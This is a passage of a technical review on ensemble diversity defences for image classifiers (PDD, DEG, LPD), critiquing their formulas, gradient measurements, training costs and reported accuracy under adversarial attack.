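Member 1 always gets the fullest interval, which will usually hold the weakest activations. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, Ke and colleagues found that their dropout greatly increased the number of activations at or near zero. If PDD has the same effect, the three fullest intervals will tend to be adjacent at the bottom of the range, as they are in the example.

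### Strength is not meaning

The intervals sort units by how strongly they respond to a given image, so the same unit can fall in different intervals on different images. Suppose a unit in member 1 responds to fur. On a picture of a distant dog, its activation is 0.3, and member 1 keeps it 90% of the time. On a close-up, its activation is 2.2, and member 1 drops it more than 90% of the time. Member 1 is therefore trained to classify each image from the features that are weak in that image, whether or not they include fur.

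Huang and colleagues justify the method by citing Ke and colleagues for the claim that features with similar activation patterns tend to have related meanings. But Ke and colleagues' evidence is for a different claim. They grouped the features of a small five-layer network by how crowded their interval was, then traced each group back to the parts of the image it responded to. The crowded groups responded to more scattered regions than the sparse ones, with an average entropy of 3.6 compared with 2.0. PDD gives each member one of the most crowded intervals, so on this evidence each member's preferred features are the most mixed.

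A fixed division of the units would not obviously be better. Unit 17 in one member does not correspond to unit 17 in another, so giving units 1–170 to member 1 and units 171–340 to member 2 would not separate their features either. To divide features by meaning, one would first have to match units across members, for example by correlating their responses over many images, and PDD does not do this.

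### The gradient penalty and the joint loss

PDD adds nothing to the loss, so the members influence one another only through the pooled counts. DEG links them more directly. For each training image, it computes every member's input gradient gₖ and adds up the cosine similarities of all pairs:

$$L_g = \sum_{1 \le i < j \le K} \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

The joint loss is the sum of the members' cross-entropies plus a multiple of this penalty:

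$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\hat{y}_k, y) + \lambda L_g$$

Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.01. If the gradients of three members have pairwise cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, the penalty is 0.7, which adds 0.007 to the loss. The penalty for three members ranges from −1.5, when the gradients point 120° apart, to 3, when they all point the same way. The DEG term in the loss can therefore vary by at most 0.045. An untrained ensemble of three members has a cross-entropy of about 13.8 on 100 classes, so the penalty probably has little influence until the members already fit the training images well.

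The idea of penalising aligned gradients was not new. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, had used the same cosines in a slightly different formula, which they called the gradient alignment loss:

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{1 \le i < j \le K} \exp\left(\cos(g_i, g_j)\right)$$

This is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine, so training puts the most weight on the pair of members that are most alike. With the cosines above, the three pairs get 42%, 35% and 23% of the weight, whereas DEG weights all pairs equally. Kariyappa and Qureshi designed their method against transfer attacks only, and tested ensembles of five members on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The method lowered the accuracy of an ensemble of ResNet-20s on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

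Kariyappa and Qureshi also found that ReLU could stop the penalty from training the network, a problem that applies to DEG too. ReLU has a derivative of zero for negative inputs, which leaves many zeros in the input gradient, and the products of these zeros carry no training signal. They replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which has a small nonzero slope for negative inputs. Huang and colleagues do not mention making this change. If they kept ReLU, that may be one reason why DEG achieved little on its own in their tests, although it helped when they added it to PDD.

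A second practical problem is division by very small numbers. Going by the measurements of Wu and colleagues, the input gradient of a PDD member typically has a length of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the product of two such lengths is about 6 × 10⁻¹². Software often guards against division by zero by replacing any product below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸. Two nearly parallel gradients, with a true cosine of 0.9, would then appear to have a cosine of about 0.0006, and the penalty would nearly vanish. An implementation should scale the gradients to length 1 in high precision before comparing them.

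### Laplace priority dropout

Wu and colleagues wanted to do without DEG because of its cost. They also suspected that the jumps in PDD's keep rate made the network less smooth. LPD begins by rounding each activation strength v to the midpoint μ of a narrow interval of width s:

$$\mu(v) = \left\lceil \frac{v}{s} \right\rceil s - 0.5\,s$$

With s = 0.1, every strength above 1.0 and up to 1.1 becomes 1.05, the midpoint of that range. LPD ignores units below a small threshold and counts how often each midpoint occurs across all members. The k-th most common midpoint becomes rₖ, the preferred strength of member k.

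The next step measures how far a unit is from its member's preference:

$$z_k(\mu) = \gamma\,\frac{n_k(\mu)}{C_k}\,(r_k - \mu)^2$$

Here nₖ(μ)/Cₖ is the share of the member's active units that have midpoint μ, and γ is a scaling constant. An exponential function then turns z into a keep rate:

$$f_k = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\exp\left(-\frac{z_k}{\lambda}\right), \qquad p_k = \alpha f_k + \beta$$

The λ in this formula is unrelated to the weight of DEG. Wu and colleagues use λ = 0.5, α = 0.85 and β = 0.127, which simplifies the keep rate to 0.85·exp(−2z) + 0.127:

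| z | Keep rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 |
| 0.5 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.143 |

The three parameters have to be tuned together. If λ fell below about 0.487 while α and β stayed the same, the keep rate at z = 0, which is a probability, would exceed 1.

### The missing scale

The table of keep rates is little guide to how LPD behaves in practice, because z depends on γ, whose value Wu and colleagues do not give. The code might contain it, but the *Publications* page of the AISP research group, which is behind both methods, links to code for the PDD paper and not for the LPD paper.

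We can see how much this matters by spreading each interval's units in the earlier 512-unit example evenly over five narrower intervals of width 0.1. The five lowest then tie for fullest, with 40 units per member in each. If LPD picks the lowest three, the preferred strengths are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. The next table shows how many units member 1 keeps on average, and how often members 1 and 3 keep a unit with strength 0.05.

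| γ | Units kept by member 1 | Keep rate at 0.05, member 1 | Keep rate at 0.05, member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 479 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| 10 | 348 | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| 100 | 160 | 0.977 | 0.582 |
| 1,000 | 106 | 0.977 | 0.129 |

At γ = 1, LPD hardly drops anything and the members have nearly the same preferences. Members 1 and 3 treat the same weak activation very differently only when γ is in the hundreds. The members are so similar at low γ because LPD's intervals are narrow. Neighbouring strengths tend to be about equally common, so the most common ones are likely to be neighbours, and the members' preferred strengths then differ by only 0.1 or 0.2. PDD avoids this problem with wide, sharp-edged intervals.

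A value of γ that works for one network may not work for another. If all activations doubled, PDD's intervals would double in width and its keep rates would stay the same. LPD's intervals would still be 0.1 wide, so the share of units in each would halve while the squared distances quadrupled, and z would double. Anyone reproducing LPD therefore has to search for γ again on each architecture and dataset, and cannot know whether the result matches the published version.

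### Errors in the analysis of LPD

Wu and colleagues chose the exponential form partly to make the method easier to analyse. Their analysis has several errors, which anyone can check against the paper's formulas and parameter values.

The published expected value of the keep rate is 0.127, and the published variance is 0.361. The expected value cannot be right, because the keep rate can approach 0.127 but is always larger. In the example with γ = 100, member 1 keeps 160 of 512 units, so its average keep rate is 0.31. The variance is also impossible. The keep rate stays within a range of width 0.85, so it would vary most if it spent half its time at each end. The largest possible variance is therefore (0.85/2)² = 0.181, half the published figure.

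Both errors seem to come from confusing a curve with a distribution. The function f has the shape of the right half of a Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak and an exponential decline, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the keep rate follows a Laplace distribution. But the height of a curve at a random point need not follow the distribution that the curve describes. A Laplace distribution also gives some probability to negative numbers, and a keep rate is never negative.

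They also place an inflection point, where the curve would change from bending one way to bending the other, at about z = 0.78, but an exponential curve has no inflection point. If the share of units stays constant, the keep rate does have one when plotted against activation strength, because z contains the squared distance to rₖ. It lies at z = 0.25, where the keep rate is 0.64. The plotted curve is therefore shaped like a bell around the preferred strength, not like a Laplace distribution.

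These mistakes do not prevent anyone from running the algorithm, but an inconsistency about frequency could change what it does. Wu and colleagues write that the keep rate is higher for units "activated more frequently in the local network", but in their formula a larger share of units makes z larger and the keep rate smaller. With γ = 10 and a strength that differs from the preferred one by 1, the keep rate is 0.82 if 1% of the units have that strength and 0.30 if 8% do.

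The share of units also disrupts the smooth decline that LPD is supposed to provide. In the example with γ = 10, member 1 keeps a unit at strength 1.95 with probability 0.33, but it keeps a lone unit at 3.55, nearly twice as far from the preferred strength, with probability 0.65 because that unit is rare. PDD also lowers the keep rate in crowded intervals outside the preferred one, so Wu and colleagues may have intended the formula and made a mistake in the sentence. Without the code, one cannot tell which version produced their results.

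Wu and colleagues' evidence that this kind of dropout makes a network smoother and its features more diverse comes from measurements of trained networks. They present their work as the first to show both effects analytically, but their derivation covers only the keep rate and does not connect it to smoothness or diversity.

### The masked layer and the test-time rule

Both papers apply the masks to the last hidden layer, described as "the last FC layer of 512 neurons before the softmax layer" (FC means fully connected). A standard ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer, the classifier, which has 100 outputs on CIFAR-100. The 512 neurons must therefore be the features that feed the classifier, unless the researchers added another layer of that size. In the loss formula that Ke and colleagues gave for their earlier method, the masked features go directly into the classifier.

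Whether the masks stay on at test time is harder to establish. The wording of the two papers and two further details suggest that they are off, but neither detail is conclusive. Ke and colleagues list their own method among those that use dropout during training, unlike stochastic activation pruning. Huang and colleagues call the ensemble "pretrained with PDD" when they describe how they measure features at test time. Anyone reproducing the PDD results can check the published code.

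If the masks are off, the textbook rule for scaling, given in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is to multiply the outputs of all units by the keep rate after training, which has the same effect as dividing by it during training. Neither central paper mentions either step. The rule would be awkward to apply with PDD because each unit's keep rate depends on the image. The defender would have to find the intervals again for every test image or use an average keep rate.

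In the example with three members, the masked activations add up to between 17% and 25% of the full total. Without the correction, turning the masks off would therefore give the classifier four to six times as much input as in training, and the differences between its logits could grow by a similar factor. If a member had learned to give the correct class a logit lead of 3 over its only serious rival, the odds would be about 20 to 1. Increasing that lead to 12 would raise the odds to about 160,000 to 1.

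The predicted label stays the same, but the factor p − y in the input gradient becomes almost 8,000 times smaller. This is close to the 10,000-fold difference between the gradients of ordinary and PDD ensembles on CIFAR-10. The match could be a coincidence, since the example's counts are invented. Still, the example shows that a missing correction could produce gradients this small without changing the features the members have learned.

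A result from the single-network method makes this explanation more plausible. Ke and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with ten-step PGD, changing each pixel value by at most about 2 out of 255. Accuracy was 9% with ordinary dropout and 60% with their version. Diversity between members cannot have caused the difference, because there was only one network. Their formula also multiplies the features by the mask without dividing by the keep rate, whereas common implementations of ordinary dropout do divide. Retraining the network with only that division added would show how much of the gain depends on scale.

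### The cost of training

Both papers give training times for three ResNet-18 members on a Tesla V100 graphics card, with batches of 64 images. The table also includes TRS, which Wu and colleagues use for comparison. TRS penalises similar gradients and trains the members to be smooth.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 1.0 |
| ADP | 64 | 1.2 |
| LPD | 80 | 1.5 |
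| PDD | 93 | 1.7 |
| DEG | 703 | 13 |
| TRS | 4,106 | 76 |

Over 200 epochs, the baseline would take 3 hours, PDD about 5 hours, DEG 39 hours and TRS nine and a half days.

DEG is slow to train because its penalty contains input gradients. Reducing the penalty means working out how each weight affects those gradients, which requires second derivatives. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that this can double the training time, but in their own measurement DEG took 13 times as long as the baseline. Comparing the gradients adds almost nothing to the training time. A cosine similarity takes on the order of n operations for gradients with n entries, not n² as both papers state, and for three members and a CIFAR image, all the cosines together need fewer than 20,000 multiplications.

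The small difference between LPD and PDD is less certain than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues measured their times on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues name CIFAR-10, yet their times for the baseline, ADP and DEG match the earlier ones to the second. Similar times are expected, because the two datasets have the same number of training images of the same size, but three exact matches suggest that Wu and colleagues copied the older figures. If so, the difference between LPD's 80 seconds and PDD's 93 may come from different software or machines.

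The clear saving in training time comes from leaving out DEG. Huang and colleagues do not report a time for PDD and DEG together, but it is unlikely to be much less than the 703 seconds for DEG alone. If so, LPD trains almost nine times as fast as the combination that Wu and colleagues compare it with. PDD without DEG would train nearly as fast as LPD, and its keep rates do not depend on an unpublished constant.

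## Measuring whether the members differ

Huang et al. and Wu et al. tested whether their training makes the members differ. In the trained networks, they measured how often the members disagree, how strongly their units respond, which parts of an image they use, and how their input gradients compare in direction and length. They made all of these measurements on unaltered images. The defence needs members that fail on different perturbed images, so the measurements are at best indirect evidence of whether the members differ in this way.

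### Disagreement

Both papers count how many members classify each test image xᵢ correctly. If l(xᵢ) is that number, K the number of members and N the number of images, the disagreement score is

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\min\{l(x_i),\,K-l(x_i)\}}{K-\lceil K/2\rceil}$$

For three members, E is the share of images that some members classify correctly and others don't. For five members, an image that splits them four to one counts as half, and one that splits them three to two counts in full. Members that give different wrong answers count as agreeing. The table includes results for Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 64 × 64 colour images in 200 classes.

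| Method | CIFAR-100, 3 members | CIFAR-100, 5 members | Tiny-ImageNet, 3 members | Tiny-ImageNet, 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.191 | 0.187 | 0.255 | 0.262 |
| ADP | 0.216 | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.305 |
| PDD | 0.243 | 0.237 | 0.390 | 0.344 |
| PDD + DEG | 0.228 | 0.246 | 0.412 | 0.413 |
| LPD | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.462 | 0.467 |

LPD scores highest throughout, but a score can also rise because the members become less accurate. If three members make independent errors and each is right with probability a, they disagree on a share 3a(1 − a) of the images. That share is 27% at 90% accuracy and 48% at 80%, although the errors are independent in both cases.

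On Tiny-ImageNet, the three-member ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images falls from 67.4% for the baseline to 64.2% for LPD. The individual members may have lost much more. If the ensemble is right exactly when most members are, and two members are right whenever the three disagree, the members' average accuracy is the ensemble's accuracy minus a third of the disagreement score. That gives 59% for the baseline and 49% for LPD. These are worst-case figures, and neither paper reports the members' actual accuracies. On CIFAR-100, PDD with DEG is only half a point less accurate than the baseline, so there is less reason to suspect weak members there.

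*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in which members become more diverse at the expense of their individual accuracy. If two members both predict 5 and then shift to 3 and 7, their average stays at 5 and they look diverse, but neither has learned anything new. Jeffares and colleagues found that members drift apart in this way when training minimises the loss of their averaged prediction. Five ResNet-18s trained this way reached 62.7% accuracy on the large image dataset ImageNet, compared with 68.1% for five trained independently.

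PDD and LPD minimise the sum of the members' own losses, so they do not directly reward members for cancelling out one another's errors. But the test that Jeffares and colleagues used would suit these methods too. It removes some members at random and measures how far the ensemble's accuracy falls, because members that only cancel out one another's errors do badly when separated.

Some evidence links disagreement between models to resistance to transfer attacks. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) examines sets of models that fit the same data almost equally well. Its experiment altered the data to attack the best model in a set, then identified the model that did best on the altered data. As the attack grew stronger, this model's predictions on the original data matched those of the attacked model less often. Because the models in such a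 set perform about equally well, poor performance cannot explain much of their disagreement, though it might in the PDD and LPD ensembles.

In the central papers' results, ensembles whose members disagree more are sometimes less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-100, members trained with PDD alone disagree more than those trained with PDD and DEG, but the ensemble's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02 is lower (22.4% compared with 29.9%). On Tiny-ImageNet, ADP's members disagree more than the baseline's, and its accuracy under the same attack is lower (3.8% compared with 5.3%).

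### Activation strengths and heat maps

Huang and colleagues also devised a feature discrimination score. For one image, let μₖ and σₖ² be the mean and variance of the activations of member k's active units in the last hidden layer. The score is

$$L_F = \sum_{1\le i<j\le K}\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

They computed the score on 2,000 CIFAR-100 test images that every ensemble in the comparison classified correctly. PDD scored well above the baseline. DEG alone did not, though adding it to PDD raised the score further.

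PDD imposes something close to a difference in mean strength. Members that differ only in scale, as in the earlier example, can also score well. If two identical members have activations with mean 1 and variance 0.25, the score is 0. Doubling one member's features and halving its classifier weights changes its mean to 2 and its variance to 1, so the score rises to 1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.8, although the members still share every weakness.

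The score can also miss real differences. If one member's units respond to fur and another's to wheels, but their activations have the same mean, the score is 0. A better comparison would correlate the units' responses across many images, since rescaling a unit does not change its correlations.

Grad-CAM provides evidence about what the members respond to by drawing a heat map of the image regions that support a predicted class. Huang and colleagues drew one map per member for a Tiny-ImageNet picture of a meatloaf, found the centre of the hottest region in each, and measured the distances between the centres. They report 24.7 for PDD, 14.3 for ADP and 8.8 for the baseline, but do not give the unit or explain how they combined the three distances.

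This is one image, and Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In the version of ResNet-18 usually used for small images, the last feature maps of a 64 × 64 image have 8 × 8 cells, so a shift of one cell in the map is eight pixels in the image. Different hot regions also would not rule out a shared weakness, because an attacker limited by ε can change every pixel at once, and so can attack the left of the meatloaf for one member and the right for another.

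### Angles between gradients

The members' input gradients are closer to what an attacker uses. Huang and colleagues plotted the average angle between these gradients on the same 2,000 CIFAR-100 images and found that adding DEG to PDD raised the mean and reduced the spread. Wu and colleagues used the first 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images and summed the cosines between the three pairs of gradients and, separately, the lengths of the three gradients. Their table gives quartiles, and its column labelled PDD is for PDD with DEG.

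| | Baseline | ADP | PDD + DEG | LPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of cosines, lower quartile | 0.376 | −0.148 | −4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sum of cosines, median | 0.606 | 0.027 | −9.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Sum of cosines, upper quartile | 0.924 | 0.277 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum of lengths, lower quartile | 0.039 | 0.445 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sum of lengths, median | 0.070 | 0.649 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
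| Sum of lengths, upper quartile | 0.398 | 2.21 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

Wu and colleagues note that LPD's upper quartile for the cosines is about 10⁷ times smaller than ADP's, and conclude that LPD keeps the gradients dissimilar without a gradient penalty. The values are too small to support that conclusion. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√3072, or 0.018, and the sum of the three pairwise cosines between three random gradients has a standard deviation of about 0.031. Such a sum would fall between LPD's lower and upper quartiles for about one image in three million, but half the images in the table fall in that range.

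LPD has no term that pushes gradients towards a right angle, although training could in principle make them more nearly perpendicular than chance would. Reducing the cosine from 0.018 to 10⁻¹¹ changes the angle by only about one degree. Single-precision arithmetic would not resolve a cosine that small, because summing 3,072 products usually leaves rounding errors far larger than 10⁻¹¹.

A more likely cause is the software's safeguard against division by zero, which can also weaken the DEG penalty. Both teams worked in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. According to one version of its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.cosine_similarity* computes

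$$\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\max(\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|,\;10^{-8})}$$

If the lengths of three gradients add up to LPD's median of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, their pairwise products add up to at most 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Dividing by 10⁻⁸ gives at most 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, so this routine would return a sum of almost zero even if all three gradients pointed in the same direction. The same safeguard could produce the PDD values, but only if one member's gradient is usually much longer than the other two.

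This explanation depends on the version of PyTorch. According to later documentation, PyTorch applies the limit of 10⁻⁸ to each length separately. LPD's average gradient length is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, just above that limit, so the limit would affect the cosines only where some members' gradients are far shorter than average. Wu and colleagues do not name the routine or the version they used. Recomputing the cosines in double precision, after scaling each gradient to length 1, would settle the question. Until someone does this, the cosines for PDD and LPD are not evidence that the gradients are perpendicular. The reduced spread of angles that Huang and colleagues observed may have the same cause, since a limit of this kind pushes every computed angle towards 90°.

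### Gradient length and smoothness

Wu and colleagues take the small gradients as a sign that LPD makes the members smoother. The results they cite connect smoothness to the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of the image, but they measured the gradient only at the image itself, where it can be small even if it is large nearby.

*TRS* (2021), which introduced the training method of that name, defines a model as β-smooth if its gradients at any two inputs differ by at most β times the distance between the inputs. This limits how fast the gradient can change anywhere. A short gradient at one input doesn't show that a model is smooth, because the gradient could still grow sharply nearby.

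LPD's gradients cannot be this short everywhere. Two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √3072 ≈ 55 apart in Euclidean distance. If a member's gradient never exceeded 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, its loss for the label "dog" could differ by at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ between any two images, so a member that classified one image as a dog with high confidence would do the same for every image.

The attack results show that the gradients become large very close to the test images. PGD at ε = 0.02 cuts the LPD ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.8% to 45.9%. For each image that the attack causes the ensemble to misclassify, some wrong label has at least as high an average probability as the correct one, so the correct label's average is at most 1/2. At least one member therefore gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 or less, so its loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Its loss on the unaltered image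 was presumably close to 0.

The perturbation changes each of 3,072 values by at most 0.02, so its Euclidean length is at most 0.02 × √3072 ≈ 1.11. Along the straight line from the image to the adversarial example, the loss therefore rises at an average rate of at least

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.02\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.62$$

and at some point on that line the gradient must be at least this long. That is about 18 million times LPD's median for all three members together. If the member started with a probability of 0.9 for the correct label instead of nearly 1, the required length would still be 0.53.

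Unusually long initial gradients cannot account for all the images that PGD fools, because only a quarter of the images have a sum of lengths above 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ and PGD fools about half. So on at least roughly a quarter of the images, the gradient starts below 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ and grows almost a millionfold within a distance of 1.11. For a gradient to grow from near zero and raise the loss by ln 2 over that distance, β must be at least 1.1. The same calculation gives almost the same minimum for the baseline, so these numbers are no evidence that LPD's members are smoother.

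All this is an inference from two of the published tables, because Wu and colleagues did not measure gradients along the path of an attack. An easy, direct check would be to compute each member's gradient at ten points between an image and its adversarial example.

### How confidence shortens the gradient

A very confident network has a short input gradient for a reason unrelated to robustness. In terms of the logits z and probabilities p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

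$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i-z_y)$$

Each term gives the direction that raises the logit of one wrong class i relative to that of the correct class y, weighted by the probability of the wrong class. If only one wrong class has a non-negligible probability and the correct class leads it by m logits, the weight is about e⁻ᵐ. A lead of 5 gives a weight of 0.007, and a lead of 20 gives 0.000000002. The softmax is then saturated, meaning that the probabilities hardly respond to changes in the logits, but perturbing the image may still shrink the lead quickly.

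Suppose a member's lead on an image is 5.3 and falls by 4.8 per unit of distance in the most damaging direction. If it keeps falling at that rate, a perturbation of length 1.10 removes it. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales the lead and its rate of fall by the same factor, so the same perturbation still removes the lead. The predicted label stays the same for every image, but the loss gradient changes. The table gives the sum of the lengths for three such members.

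| Logits multiplied by | Lead | Sum of gradient lengths | Closest published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.072 | 0.070 (baseline) |
| 3 | 15.9 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ (PDD + DEG) |
| 4 | 21.2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ (LPD) |

With starting values chosen to match the baseline, logits four times as large would alone account for the two-million-fold difference between the baseline and LPD. In the earlier example of PDD, turning the masks off without correcting the scale made the classifier's input four to six times as large. LPD may do more than enlarge the logits, since its members may also have learned different features, but gradient length cannot distinguish a more robust member from a more confident one.

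ADP provides a check on this explanation. It is designed to leave some probability on the wrong classes, which should prevent saturation, and its median sum of gradient lengths is nine times the baseline's. Yet its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02 is 39.0%, compared with 7.5% for the baseline. If shorter gradients meant greater robustness, ADP should have been less accurate than the baseline under this attack.

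Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect of scale on another CIFAR-10 defence. On the original network, nearly every entry of the gradient had been rounded to exactly zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the gradients usable and the attack much more effective.

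PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small gradients do not stop it as long as the signs are correct. It fails when entries round to zero or when rounding errors determine their signs. Saturation can therefore inflate both accuracy under attack and apparent smoothness.

### Measuring the margin instead

The simplest remedy is to leave out the softmax and measure the logit margin, which is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival:

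$$m_k(x) = z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

Here z stands for the logits of member k. Croce and Hein note that the margin relates directly to the classifier's decision, since the predicted label is wrong when the margin is negative. The margin's gradient does not vanish when the network is confident, so the cosine between two members' margin gradients is still meaningful.

Multiplying the logits by a constant also multiplies the margin gradient by that constant, so the gradient's length alone would again be misleading. Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient removes the constant and gives a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest wrong label. In the example above, the estimate is 5.3/4.8 ≈ 1.10 before the change of scale and 21.2/19.2 ≈ 1.10 after it. If LPD makes its members more robust, this ratio should be larger for LPD than for the baseline.

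The strongest rival class may differ between members. If the strongest rival for an image of a dog is "cat" for one member and "horse" for another, their margin gradients point towards different mistakes and may look dissimilar for that reason alone. An attacker can still push all the members towards "cat". The comparison should therefore be repeated with the same wrong class for every member.

Even good measurements of direction and smoothness need careful interpretation. *TRS* illustrates how two decision boundaries can be arbitrarily close together yet perpendicular almost everywhere if both zigzag finely enough. Perpendicular gradients at the test images would then offer little protection. Making the members smoother without controlling their gradients can also reduce diversity. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that lowering the members' Lipschitz constant, which limits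 how fast their outputs can change, made each member more robust but also made them more alike, so attacks transferred between them more often.

### Testing transfer between members

The most direct measure is to attack one member at a time and see which others the resulting adversarial examples fool. Yang and colleagues did this for DVERGE, their method of training members to have different weaknesses. They picked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that every member classified correctly and attacked each member with 50-step PGD from five random starts at ε = 0.03. They arranged the success rates in a matrix, with a row for each member attacked and a column for each member tested.

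In a three-member DVERGE ensemble, only 3–6% of the adversarial examples for one member fooled another, compared with 60–70% for ADP. In an ensemble trained with Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient alignment loss, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members, even though the loss directly penalises similar gradients. Wu and colleagues measured a median sum of cosines of 0.027 for ADP, which is about what random directions would give. The transfer rates and the cosines come from networks trained by different teams, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that nearly perpendicular gradients can occur alongside high transfer.

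The full matrix of transfer rates is more useful than its average, which can hide a pair of members with similar weaknesses. In one five-member DVERGE ensemble, 79% of the second member's adversarial examples fooled the fourth, and 48% of the fourth's fooled the second. If the other eighteen entries were all 5%, the average would be only 11%. An attacker who found this pair could fool two of the five members with little more effort than fooling one.

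More recent work uses the same basic test. *CEAR* (2026) attacks one network at a time and records the success rate across the ensemble. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) count the different perturbations of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models, then divide by the size of the pool. For three members and a target of two, the result is 1/3 if one perturbation fools two of them and 2/3 if the attacker needs a separate one for each. Only the first case threatens an averaging ensemble directly, since all its members see the same image.

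Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared three pools of MNIST classifiers. The networks in the first pool differed only in their starting weights. Those in the second also differed in data augmentation, training split, optimisation and regularisation, and those in the third had different architectures as well. The third pool needed clearly more perturbations. It also had the highest average accuracy, at 99.2%, so weak models do not explain its diversity. The members of a PDD ensemble share an architecture and a training set, which makes them more like the first two pools.

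In a second experiment, twenty networks were trained further on labels from a single teacher network. Attackers then needed fewer perturbations to fool 85% of the pool, while the success rate of attacks on individual networks hardly changed. Testing each network's robustness separately would have missed this new shared weakness.

Neither central paper reports a transfer matrix for its members. Anyone who computes one for PDD or LPD has to allow for saturation, because an attack that fails on the member it targets will rarely fool another. *TRS* counts a transfer only if both models are right on the original image and wrong on the altered one. The transfer rate should then be the share of attacks successful on their target that also fool the other member. If PGD fools member 1 on 40% of the images and the same perturbations fool member 2 on 30%, all of them among that 40%, the raw rate is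 30%, but the rate among successful attacks is 75%. Attacking the margin instead of the cross-entropy would make fewer attacks fail on their target.

Low transfer between members is not enough to make an ensemble robust. The three-member DVERGE ensembles kept only 10.2% accuracy when Yang and colleagues attacked all the members together at ε = 0.02. Even when a perturbation computed for one member causes no errors in the others, another perturbation within the same bound may cause errors in all of them.

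## The reported accuracy under attack and how far to trust it

Attacking the whole ensemble tests the defence more directly than any measure of diversity does, and both central papers report many such attacks. Huang and colleagues trained ensembles of ResNet-18s on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, mostly with three members and sometimes with five. They attacked them using version 1.1 of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library. They ran BIM and PGD for ten steps, with bounds chosen to match those of Pang and colleagues, and CW for 1,000 steps.

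The evaluation also included the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes the most influential pixel values one after another. Each change was 0.1, and a parameter γ capped the share of values the attack could alter. On a CIFAR image, γ = 0.05 allows changes to about 154 of the 3,072 values.

Wu and colleagues used the same library and the same five attacks on three-member ensembles but did not report the number of PGD steps. Neither paper reports PGD's step size or number of random starts.

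### Main results

The table shows accuracy in percent for three members under white-box attacks. "None" means unaltered images.

| Dataset | Attack | Baseline | ADP | PDD + DEG | LPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.4 | – |
| | PGD, ε = 0.02 | 63.4 | 72.8 | 69.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| | PGD, ε = 0.02 | 7.5 | 39.0 | 33.9 | 45.9 |
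| | PGD, ε = 0.04 | 0.4 | 15.3 | 13.4 | 27.5 |
| | CW | 0.1 | 0.8 | 61.6 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 80.3 | 80.4 | 79.8 | – |
| | PGD, ε = 0.02 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 29.9 | – |
| | CW | 0.4 | 1.9 | 53.6 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | None | 67.4 | 66.9 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| | PGD, ε = 0.02 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 17.5 | 25.3 |
| | JSMA, γ = 0.05 | 43.6 | 47.7 | 65.8 | 69.7 |
| | CW | 3.6 | 1.0 | 27.8 | 25.3 |

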